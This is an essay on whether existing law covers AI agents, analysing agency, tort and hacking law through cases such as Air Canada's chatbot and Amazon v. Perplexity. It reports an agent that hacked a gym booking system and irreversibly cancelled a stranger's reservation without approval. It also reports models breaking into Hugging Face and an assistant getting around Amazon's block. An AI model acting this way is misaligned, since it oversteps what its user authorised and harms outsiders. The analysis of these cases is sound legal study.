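# Which Legal Assumptions AI Agents Break and Which They Only Strain

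## What does it take for an AI agent to break a legal rule rather than strain it?

An AI agent is a software system that takes a goal, plans the steps towards it and acts through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card, with little human review of each step. Businesses and private users already rely on agents to write code, book travel, buy goods and send messages. When an agent causes harm or makes a bad deal, a court or regulator has to decide who is responsible, mostly using rules that judges and legislators made before such systems existed. Those rules assume certain facts, such as that a human being chose to do the act in dispute. Much of the legal dispute over AI agents is about whether those facts still hold, and what follows where they do not.

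### The claim that existing law is enough

In the autumn of 2026, senior figures in and around the Trump administration argued that existing liability law is a better safeguard than new rules. David Sacks, the White House "AI czar" until March, told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). On September 15, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). President Trump went further, claiming that the United States already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

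For Bloomberg, Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, spoke to experts who doubted that current cybersecurity and product liability law is strong enough, and found few precedents on who pays for a rogue agent or how careful a developer has to be. One of those experts, University of Houston law professor Gabriel Weil, warned that when an AI agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it, "no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In his own essay, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil proposes three legal changes to make liability work, so he shares Bessent's aim but denies that current law achieves it. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees gaps in the law, above all for model developers.

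The optimistic view has support outside politics too. Earl (2025), writing for the law firm Perkins Coie in *Agentic AI Is New—But We Already Have The Tools To Regulate It*, says that consumer protection, privacy, intellectual property, product liability, tort and antidiscrimination law all apply to agents with equal force. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm sues AI companies, told Axios for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much of what is needed. Their agreement gives the view some weight, because a lawyer at a firm that advises businesses and a lawyer who sues them have different reasons to say this.

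People in this debate often claim both that existing law already covers what AI agents do and that governments need no further regulation. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, objects that the second claim does not follow from the first, because a person can want companies to pay for harm and also want rules that prevent it. The administration has also been inconsistent about liability. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an earlier White House framework that advised states against holding developers liable for what other people unlawfully do with their models. Bessent referred to a request for a liability exemption, but at least in the plan of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the request was for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety conversations, which has little to do with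 who compensates a victim. OpenAI, however, had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms. Whether existing law covers AI agents is a separate question from whether governments should regulate further, and lawyers can examine it rule by rule.

### Who stands around an agent

Axios reported that a man in Australia asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer from the class.

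The developer is the company that built the underlying model or the agent. The deployer is the business that put the agent into service, and may be the same company. The user is the man who gave the agent its task, and on the reported facts neither he nor anyone else asked for a hack. The bumped customer and the operator of the booking system are third parties, who never agreed to deal with an agent. A cloud company that hosts the model may also be involved. If the model is freely downloadable, the developer may not know who is running it.

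Earl says that contracts between these companies will settle, in the first instance, who bears a loss. That is plausible for her example of a shopping agent that buys too much, because the consumer, merchant and toolmaker may all have agreed terms with one another. It helps the bumped customer much less, because a contract ordinarily binds only its parties. A clause between developer and deployer can decide which of them ends up paying, but not whether either owes anything to someone outside the contract.

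In law, an agent is a person whom someone else, the principal, has authorised to perform acts that bind the principal, such as an estate agent or a company's buyer. Calling an AI system an agent does not make it one in the legal sense. Technical definitions also vary. *Law-Following AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe and coauthors, reserves the term for systems that perform computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. Competence affects how much an agent can do and how much damage it can cause, but for many legal rules the absence of human review matters more, because even an incompetent program can act without any person having decided on the act if nobody monitors it.

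### Civil and criminal liability, and where the rules come from

In a civil case, the person who suffered the loss sues, usually for money, and in the United States generally has to show that the facts they allege are more likely than not true. Most claims over accidents belong to tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. Under negligence, the main tort, a defendant pays only for failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. Strict liability requires no proof of fault. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes in order to punish, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and usually has to prove a guilty state of mind (mens rea). Regulators can also impose fines under their own statutes.

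The question of whether existing law is enough can therefore have more than one answer for the same incident. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) covers a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face during a test. Lawyers told Tucker that lawsuits were possible but that any criminal case would face an extremely high burden.

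Much US tort, contract and agency law is common law, which judges have developed case by case and which differs from state to state. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, publishes summaries of it called Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Restatements are useful for finding hidden assumptions because their drafters had to state what a rule requires in a sentence or two.

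### The law of the horse

Lawyers had this argument about the internet first. In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a conference on cyberspace law that the subject made as little sense as a "law of the horse". He argued that a course on cases about horse sales, horse races and people kicked by horses would teach less than courses on property, contract and tort. He thought the same was true of computers, so lawyers should get the general rules right and then apply them to computers.

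Lawrence Lessig replied in 1999 with an example that is directly relevant to AI agents. A law against selling pornography to children works in a shop partly because the shopkeeper can see that the customer is a child. On the internet at the time, the seller could not see the customer. The law's words and purpose had not changed, but a fact it depended on was gone. Ryan Calo extended the argument to robots in 2015. He held that robots differ from the internet in having bodies, in seeming like social beings to people, and in what he called emergence, which is useful behaviour that their makers did not foresee. Emergence matters most for software agents.

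In April 2023, four US agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, supported Easterbrook's side in a joint statement that their existing powers apply to automated systems. The commission's chair, Lina Khan, said that there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books. She was right, but this settles less than it seems to, because the agencies were writing mainly about discrimination and unfair practices, where a company can often be liable for its system's effects regardless of what anyone there intended. Where guilt depends on what somebody knew, there must still be a person who knew it, even without an exemption for AI.

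Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, attacks what he calls "technological exceptionalism", the habit of assuming that AI is uniquely disruptive and that liability law must therefore fail. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he limits the distinctive problems to complex systems and systems that benefit third parties, and compares the difficulty of proving causation to one that courts already handle in medical malpractice. The advocacy group Better Markets takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that negligence, product liability, fiduciary duty, intent and agency law all centre on a person, and that with AI that person is often missing. But product liability does not fit that argument. As Better Markets itself describes it, product liability depends on whether a product was defective, and a court can decide whether a toaster that caught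 fire was defective without finding anyone who made a decision at the time.

In 2007, the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses drew more careful distinctions among the problems new technology can create for law. It may allow conduct that no law addresses, which may call for a new rule. It may make it uncertain how an old rule applies. It may make a rule over-inclusive, so that it covers conduct its makers had no reason to forbid, or under-inclusive, so that it misses conduct they would have wanted to cover. Or it may make a rule obsolete, because the facts that justified it are no longer true. If software does the shopping, a duty to show product information to shoppers may become under-inclusive or obsolete, because a seller can comply in full without informing anybody.

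*Structuring Techlaw*, a 2021 article by Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard, distinguishes three kinds of legal uncertainty. Lawyers may be unsure whether a rule applies, whether it ought to apply given its purpose, or which institution should decide. Bessent, Sacks and Marcus are arguing mostly about which institution should decide. The experts who spoke to Bloomberg were worried about whether the rules apply at all, and preferring courts to regulators does not address that concern.

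### A test in three steps

None of these schemes quite separates a rule that has become harder to use from one that no longer works, and writers on AI agents often blur the two. The Regulatory Review, for example, says that the assumptions behind consumer disclosure "break down" when an agent does the buying, then says in the next paragraph that agents "strain" the same body of law. A workable test needs three steps.

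The test for whether an AI agent breaks a legal rule starts with the rule's premise, the fact about the world that the rule needs to work. For example, *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) observes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. The next step is to ask whether a capable AI agent makes that premise false, or only makes it hard to prove or makes mistakes about it more serious. If the premise is false, the last step is to look for another existing rule that reaches an acceptable result.

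| Outcome | Is the premise still true? | Does another existing rule fill the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Strain | Yes, but the rule is harder to apply or prove, or matters more often or for larger sums | The question does not arise |
| Break with a substitute | No | Yes, with an acceptable result |
| Break without a substitute | No | No existing rule gives an answer that serves the doctrine's purpose |

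The opacity of AI models often only strains liability rules, though many writers treat it as defeating liability altogether. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact alone, without access to the underlying data. Somebody may still have been careless, but the claimant has to prove it with other evidence.

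Most of the difficulty lies in the first step, stating the rule's premise. Nearly every rule breaks if the premise is stated too broadly ("a human acts"), and none does if it is stated too narrowly. In Tucker's report, Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers' position to that of a tiger's owner who left the cage unlocked but did not intend the attack and may have been miles away when it happened. If negligence requires only a person who could have taken care at some earlier point, an agent acting alone does not falsify its premise, but it may falsify the premise of a crime if that crime requires a person who intended the particular intrusion.

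The third step also requires judgment, because what is "acceptable" depends on the doctrine's purpose. Compensation from a company's insurer may serve the purpose of tort law but do nothing for a criminal law meant to mark blame. Deciding what counts as existing law takes judgment too. Herbosch, for example, would have courts treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. Common-law judges routinely extend rules by analogy, so an extension they could reach by ordinary reasoning counts as existing law, but a rule that only a legislature could make does not. Reasonable lawyers will disagree about how to classify some proposals.

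A legal rule that AI agents only strain now could break as the technology changes. One way to judge an AI agent's conduct is to ask whether it would have been illegal if a human had done it. This works tolerably well for an agent that sends emails and fills in forms. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* predicts that the comparison will become strained as agents communicate in artificial languages and reason in internal states that are not words. The paper suggests it may even become incoherent, because jurors would have to imagine a human doing what no human could do.

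### The vending machine

The test is easier to see with a simple machine that nobody thinks is intelligent. A contract needs an offer and an acceptance, and the law traditionally assumes that a person on each side decides to make that particular bargain. That assumption is false when a customer puts a coin into a vending machine, because the owner may be asleep and the machine cannot agree to anything. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English case about an automatic ticket machine at a garage, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner makes the offer in advance, by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and that the customer accepts by paying. The machine breaks the assumption, but this substitute works well because the owner has already fixed the price and what the customer gets for it.

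In the same case, the ticket machine strained the rule that a business must give customers notice of its terms before the contract is made. The ticket referred to conditions posted inside the garage, one of which excluded liability for injury, and Mr Thornton was badly hurt there. A customer can ask a shop clerk about the terms before paying, but a machine issues its ticket when the bargain is already complete. The court held that the condition came too late to bind him. The rule's premise, that a business can bring its terms to a customer's attention in time, remained true, because the garage could have put up a bigger sign where drivers would see it before reaching the machine.

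Criminal law has an example of a rule that broke with no other rule to take its place. English law once had several offences of obtaining something by deception, all of which required deceiving a human. In 1887 a court held that someone who fed a brass disc into a cigarette machine was still guilty of theft, because he had taken goods. But a person who used false card details to get a service from a fully automated website had deceived nobody and had taken no property that could be stolen. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, identified this gap in 2002. The Fraud Act 2006 extended fraud to false representations submitted to a machine and created an offence of obtaining services dishonestly.

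The 2006 Act is evidence that legislators saw a gap, but it doesn't prove that one existed, because parliaments also legislate to remove a doubt that the courts might have resolved, or to be seen to act. The older cases are better proof, because they required a deceived human being and left judges little room to drop the requirement. Sponsors of the bills on AI agents now before Congress evidently believe that current law falls short, and they may or may not be right. Nor does a lack of legislation show that current law is adequate. Clarkson blames "complete political gridlock in Washington" for the lack of federal rules, and a gridlocked legislature can leave a real gap open for years.

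## When does the law treat an AI agent's act as the act of its user or company?

A company acts through people, and agency law sets out when those people's acts count as the company's. The same rules apply to an individual who sends someone else on an errand. Many of these rules exist to protect outsiders. They determine, for example, whether a shop that sold goods to someone's assistant can hold the employer to the deal, and whether a delivery driver's employer has to pay a pedestrian the driver injured. The duties an agent owes its principal (the person or company it acts for), such as loyalty, are a separate matter.

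### How one person's act binds another

Under section 1.01 of the 2006 Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agency relationship starts when one person, the principal, shows that they want another person to act on their behalf and subject to their control, and the other person agrees. Nobody needs to sign anything or use the word "agent", but the principal has to keep the right to give new instructions and to end the arrangement.

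A deal the agent makes binds the principal if the agent had authority to make it. Actual authority covers what the principal told the agent to do, plus whatever the agent could reasonably take the instruction to include. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a boss who hands an assistant a document at 3 p.m., says it must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day, and takes a phone call before the assistant can ask questions. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the post office $75. They think the assistant probably had authority to do that, because the job was urgent and the boss gave no other direction. The assistant probably would not have had authority to charter a helicopter.

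Apparent authority protects outsiders who could not have known about the principal's private instructions to an agent. It arises when the principal's words or actions lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. If a company seats a man at a desk marked "Purchasing", it cannot avoid an order he places by showing that a memo limited him to $500. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects outsiders to make the same argument about AI agents on company websites. A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act later by accepting its benefits while knowing what happened.

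Accidents and other torts follow different rules. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, an employer is liable for a tort that an employee commits within the scope of employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This rule is called vicarious liability. A van driver who speeds to make a delivery is acting within the scope of employment, but one who takes the van to rob a bank is not, because the robbery serves no purpose of the employer's. An employee, under this rule, is someone whose principal has the right to control the manner and means of the work, so even an unpaid helper can qualify. A person who hires an independent contractor, such as a plumber who does the job in his own way, is usually not liable for the contractor's torts.

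### Software as an instrument

A comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement explains that a principal or agent must be a person, meaning someone who can hold rights and owe duties, which rules out animals and objects. The comment also addresses software, and describes today's programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Someone whose software goes wrong in a way nobody foresaw is therefore in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty instrument.

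Section 1.01 supports the same conclusion, since a program cannot consent to serve anyone in the sense of accepting legal duties. Agency law's assumption that the agent agrees to act therefore breaks for AI agents. This causes few problems for contracts, because the instrument rule takes its place. Under that rule, an order that a program places is its user's order, much as a typed letter comes from the person at the typewriter.

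The classification matters more in tort. Someone whose tool hurts a stranger is normally liable only if they were careless, whereas an employer is liable for an employee's carelessness even if the employer was careful. An injured stranger would therefore do better if the AI agent were classified as an employee. A merchant should want its customer's agent to be classified as a tool, because the customer then cannot argue that the agent exceeded its authority.

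In *AI and Liability*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that the Restatement's answer is wrong for AI agents. He says they are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them as such. In his view, a company is responsible for the errors of the human writers it hires, so excusing it when it replaces them with AI would reward it for doing so. Desai and Riedl, by contrast, fear that if lawyers talk about software as though it were a human agent, they may end up giving it legal personhood, which companies could then use to avoid liability. Both sides want companies to be responsible for what their software does, and courts have so far reached that result without deciding that any program is a legal agent.

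### Companies and their software in court

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at full price and claim the reduced rate within 90 days. Its answer linked to another page of the site, where the airline said it gave no such refund after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

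British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected this argument in February 2024. The tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, and said it would comply. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a small case that is often cited, but the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave wrong information, without booking or buying anything. Air Canada's argument was also weak, because the airline could hardly have denied responsibility if a human employee had given Moffatt the same advice.

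A German court used similar reasoning in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users can check the answers and generally know not to trust AI blindly. According to Schneier, the court rejected both defences and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, so it did not need to treat the AI as an agent. A traditional search result mostly directs the reader to what somebody else wrote, whereas a summary is new text. Schneier thinks the ruling might not hold, but could be devastating for the feature if it does. He calculates from a 10% error rate and five trillion searches a year that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries every second, though this assumes that every search produces a summary.

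*Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California, does rely on agency law. Workday sells software that screens job applicants for employers. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through it without success and sued Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability (Lathrop GPM, *What Are Agentic AI Systems?*). Workday replied that it was not his employer. But the federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and in July 2024 the court let the claims proceed on that basis, because employers had allegedly given Workday the task of rejecting candidates, which they traditionally do themselves. In May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

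The legal agent in *Mobley* was Workday, a company that can agree to act for others and can pay damages, so the case is consistent with the Restatement's view of programs. Frankfurt Kurnit blurs this by describing the court as reasoning that Workday's AI tools could function as the employer's agent. Outsiders normally invoke agency to hold a principal liable for an agent's acts, but Mobley invoked it to hold the agent itself liable, under statutes that expressly name agents.

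Agency law needs a principal, and in these cases the courts easily identified a responsible company. That requirement comes under strain when several companies might be responsible. Frankfurt Kurnit expects identifying the responsible company to get harder as businesses chain together agents from different vendors. A California statute in force since January 2026, AB 316, stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which rules out an argument like Air Canada's. But as the law firm Baker McKenzie points out, the statute preserves other defences, including those about causation and foreseeability, so it does not settle which company in a chain is liable.

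### The fitness class: tool, employee or contractor?

The Australian fitness-class incident is harder because the software did something its user had not asked for, and did it to someone who had no dealings with him. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that the user, whom the press calls Andrew, found booking his morning workouts a chore and gave the job to OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. The agent found a way around the gym's limit on advance bookings. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that it could book months beyond the limit, while Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) reports several weeks. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top.

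The agent replied that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent had tested this by successfully cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cybersecurity agency, noted that Andrew had not explicitly approved the cancellation and that the agent could not reverse it.

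Suppose first that Andrew had sent a human assistant, and that ordinary US rules applied. The assistant would have had actual authority to book classes and ask for a better place on the list. No reasonable assistant would think this included cancelling a stranger's place. The early bookings are less clear, since many people would be pleased with an assistant who found a way to get them. If Andrew kept those classes after learning how the agent got them, a court could well find that he had ratified the bookings. But he asked the agent to undo the removal, which is the opposite of ratifying it. Apparent authority does not help the stranger either, because the stranger never relied on anything Andrew said or did.

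That leaves tort, where the result depends on what kind of thing the agent is.

| If the agent is treated as | Does Andrew pay for the removal? | Whom else could the stranger sue? |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | Only if he was careless | The developer or deployer, with proof of negligence or a defective product |
| An employee | Probably, even if he was careful | The employee, if human; nobody in that position if software |
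| An independent contractor | Usually not | The contractor, if it is a person or a company |

If the agent is a tool, the best evidence against Andrew is that when he asked to move up the waitlist, he knew the agent had already got past one of the gym's limits, and he did not tell it to leave other customers alone. He may have had no reason to expect a hack when he made his first request, but a court could find it careless to make the later one without that instruction. It might also think few people would foresee an assistant cancelling a stranger's booking as an experiment.

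If the law treats the agent as an employee, Andrew can be liable even if he was careful. The removal was a bad way of doing the job he had assigned, but it served his purpose, so it probably falls within the scope of employment. But section 7.07 first requires a tort by the employee. Software has no legal duties to breach, so a court would have to ask whether a human who did the same thing would be liable. Andrew also had little control over the manner and means of the work, which the model's training shaped far more than he did. Australian courts would face a further difficulty, because in *Bird v DP* (2024) the High Court refused to extend vicarious liability to relationships that merely resemble employment.

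The contractor comparison is the worst for the stranger. Andrew would have to pay only if he had been careless in choosing the contractor, or if the work fell within one of a few exceptions, such as inherently dangerous jobs. Otherwise the stranger would have to sue the contractor, but no court will hear a claim against software. If a company ran the agent as a service and took on the booking itself, the company could be the contractor, and the stranger could sue it. With open-source software that users run themselves, there may be no such company.

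So the premise that an injured outsider can sue the agent is false for AI agents. This matters because human agents remain liable for their own torts even when they act for someone else, and an agent who makes a deal without authority is generally liable to the other party for the loss. These rules give an outsider someone to sue when the principal is not liable. Human agents often have little money, but the prospect of a lawsuit also makes them careful. The nearest substitute is a claim against the developer or deployer, which usually requires proof of carelessness or a defect. If everyone involved took reasonable care and the software was not defective, the premise breaks without a substitute, because current agency law gives the outsider no remedy.

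*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a less rigid approach based on factors that tort courts already use, including control, authorisation, foreseeability and how far the agent departed from its assigned task. These factors would distinguish Andrew's first request from his second better than the labels do, but they still could not give a claimant someone to sue if nobody had done anything wrong.

### Does a user's permission get an agent past the owner?

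A principal cannot usually give an agent rights that the principal lacks. A club member may send a friend to collect a forgotten coat, but the member's permission does not oblige the club to let the friend in. *Amazon v. Perplexity* raises the same problem for AI agents that visit websites for their users.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional AI assistant. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that when a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use its store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert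 AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's account that it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute, and its California counterpart. On March 9, 2026, the trial court granted a preliminary injunction, which would have kept the assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court thought Amazon was likely to win because Amazon had not authorised the access, regardless of whether its customers had. The court relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which held in 2016 that a website can revoke another company's access even if users have shared their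 passwords with that company. The injunction was on hold during Perplexity's appeal.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction on August 4. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person", and only the user's browser, never Perplexity's servers, communicated with Amazon. On those facts, the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, adds that the judges invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to prosecution.

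The court decided who had entered the site, so it did not have to decide whether a customer can authorise an agent that Amazon has banned. It also left tort claims open, and noted in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service with users. As an example of such terms working, Ropes & Gray cite LinkedIn, which failed to stop the data company hiQ under the CFAA but then won on its user agreement and ended up with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

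Calling the assistant a tool therefore moved responsibility from Perplexity to its users, who may be breaking their own agreements with Amazon. Commenting on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against those users. He also expects courts to look closely at how much a provider helps, and to treat the provider as the legally relevant actor beyond some undefined point. Ropes & Gray similarly suggest that an agent's design may matter. If the agent contacted Amazon from its developer's servers, the developer might be the one who accessed the site, even if the shopper gave the same instruction and received the same parcel. That distinction may suit a statute about access to computers, but it seems a poor guide to who should pay for a mistaken purchase or an injury.

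MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that Amazon asked for a rehearing on August 18, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents. On September 10, the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Back in the trial court, Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove this and the statement concerned which computers contacted the store, the August ruling may not protect Perplexity for long.

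At about the same time, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and told Muse's users in a popup that an unauthorised AI agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". For now, a user's permission may keep an agent's developer from violating hacking law, at least in the western states and with a design like Comet's, but it does not oblige the website's owner to let the agent in.

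### Are technical limits enough?

Desai and Riedl make the fullest case that society can manage AI agents with what it already has. They want engineers to treat agency law as a specification, a list of the problems that principals have had with human agents over the centuries, and to solve those problems in ways that suit software. They do not want courts to apply agency law to software directly. A human agent who might exceed his authority needs incentives and the threat of dismissal, but they argue that a program can be stopped more simply because it has to work through other programs that can refuse its requests.

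Desai and Riedl's main example is the API, or application programming interface, the set of requests that one program will accept from another. An airline's API might let an agent search for flights and buy a ticket, but offer no way to change the price. The agent can send any request, but the airline's server will carry out only those the API allows. Desai and Riedl point out that more than $1 trillion of US online retail already runs on arrangements like these. Where APIs leave room for bad choices, Desai and Riedl rely on value alignment, which means training a model to act on what people want when their instructions don't cover a situation. They would also have agents explain their plans, so that a user can step in beforehand or correct a mistake afterwards.

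This is sensible engineering and probably prevents many errors, but it did not stop the fitness-class agent. The gym's API, which the argument needs to act as a barrier, let one customer cancel another's reservation. Neither Andrew nor the agent's developer had built that API, and a limit on somebody else's server is only as good as that person's security. Comet avoids the usual barrier by working through the pages that a human shopper sees. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that agents built on language models have no discrete limit on the actions they can generate. Preventing harmful actions therefore depends heavily on alignment, which did not protect the stranger's place in the queue.

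Kolt (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed, and that governing them will take new technical and legal infrastructure. Desai and Riedl answer that software remedies would work better than the human remedies he is looking for. Neither side thinks that courts can simply apply the rules for human agents, but they disagree about whether the existing technical infrastructure is good enough. The gym example suggests that Kolt is right that at least part of it is inadequate, because an agent may encounter thousands of servers whose owners never expected software to look for their mistakes.

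Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* argues that courts often cannot tell what an AI agent had authority to do, because rules on authority assume that a person approved or acted on each decision, and an AI agent may take the decisive step without any human check. But agency law never seems to have required approval of each decision. The boss in Desai and Riedl's example did not approve the $150 courier either. People appoint agents so that they don't have to approve every step, and courts have always had to work out afterwards what a loose instruction allowed.

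AI agents do change how a court decides whether an act was authorised. The Restatement's test for actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably understood, and a program has no understanding that the law recognises. A court can keep the reasonableness part of the test and ask what a reasonable person with the same instructions would have thought they were free to do. The evidence may be better than usual, because written prompts, permission settings and logs leave a record that spoken instructions do not. Some cases would be easy, such as Desai and Riedl's hypothetical agent that is told to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a plane ticket to Japan.

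Smaller mistakes are harder to judge. In 2025 a Washington Post columnist, Geoffrey Fowler, found that OpenAI's agent had spent $31 on a dozen eggs. A court might well decide that a reasonable assistant would have asked first. But the shop saw only an ordinary order from a customer's account and could not have known what Fowler had told the agent. Frankfurt Kurnit think such cases will depend on what the consumer delegated, what the setup led the shop to believe, and whether the agent asked for confirmation before it paid. Courts can examine all three under existing rules, so the premise that authority has knowable limits is strained but still true. It will be hardest to apply when a user gives an agent a broad goal, a saved payment card and no spending limit.

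## Can an AI agent owe its user loyalty?

OpenAI's agent probably just made a mistake when it bought Geoffrey Fowler $31 eggs. He would have had a more serious complaint if the agent had picked them because the shop paid OpenAI a commission. Human agents have always faced such temptations, which is why agency law imposes duties on them toward their principals.

### What a human agent owes

Suppose a traveller hires a man to find and buy her a cheap flight to Boston. Section 8.01 of the Restatement makes him a fiduciary, who must put her interests ahead of his own in this work. This duty of loyalty forbids him to take a secret commission from an airline, act for the airline in the same sale, or use her private information for his own purposes. A duty of disclosure requires him to make a reasonable effort to tell her facts she would want to know, such as a likely strike. A duty of care requires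 the competence that agents normally show in similar work, and a duty of obedience requires him to follow her lawful instructions and stay within his authority.

If he breaches these duties, she can claim damages for her loss, make him hand over any profit he made, and end the arrangement. He may also lose his licence, if his trade requires one, and other customers may hear about it. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* quotes Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who wrote that fiduciary law replaces supervision in advance with deterrence, much as criminal law punishes bank robbers instead of searching everyone who enters a bank. The traveller therefore doesn't have to think of every way the man might cheat her and forbid each one.

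This works only if the human agent knows who his principal is and she can find out whether he serves anyone else. Outsiders may lie to him or bribe him, but they cannot directly change how he reasons. He also has to care about losing money, work or reputation. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues, 2026) argues that none of these conditions holds for AI agents, and that software cannot fulfil any of the four duties.

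### Who else the agent works for

According to Cheong and colleagues, a human agent answers to one principal, whereas several parties shape what an AI agent does: the companies that trained and host the model, the developer that built a product around it, and the user. The user usually cannot see the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model before the user types anything.

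Lawyers, trustees and brokers commonly owe loyalty to several people at once, and the Restatement lets an agent serve principals with conflicting interests if all of them give informed consent. Agency law does require that a principal be able to discover a conflict and refuse it. That would be difficult in Kolt's example, where one customer's AI agent negotiates a price with another customer's AI agent and the same company runs both. A human broker in that position would need consent from both sides, but a company with millions of users could hardly get specific, informed consent for every such pairing.

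Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, calls developers shadow principals because their influence over an agent is persistent, extensive and obscured, though incomplete. If the traveller uses an AI agent to book her flight, she is the principal, since the ticket is for her and she pays for it. The developer is hard to call a second principal, because it gives no instructions about this trip and isn't bound by the purchase. But it isn't an outsider like the airline either, because it can influence how the agent ranks flights. Lee thinks today's agency law lacks adequate tools for such a party, but she wants to adapt the doctrine rather than abandon it. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term more broadly, to include platforms and advertisers.

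### Sponsored flights

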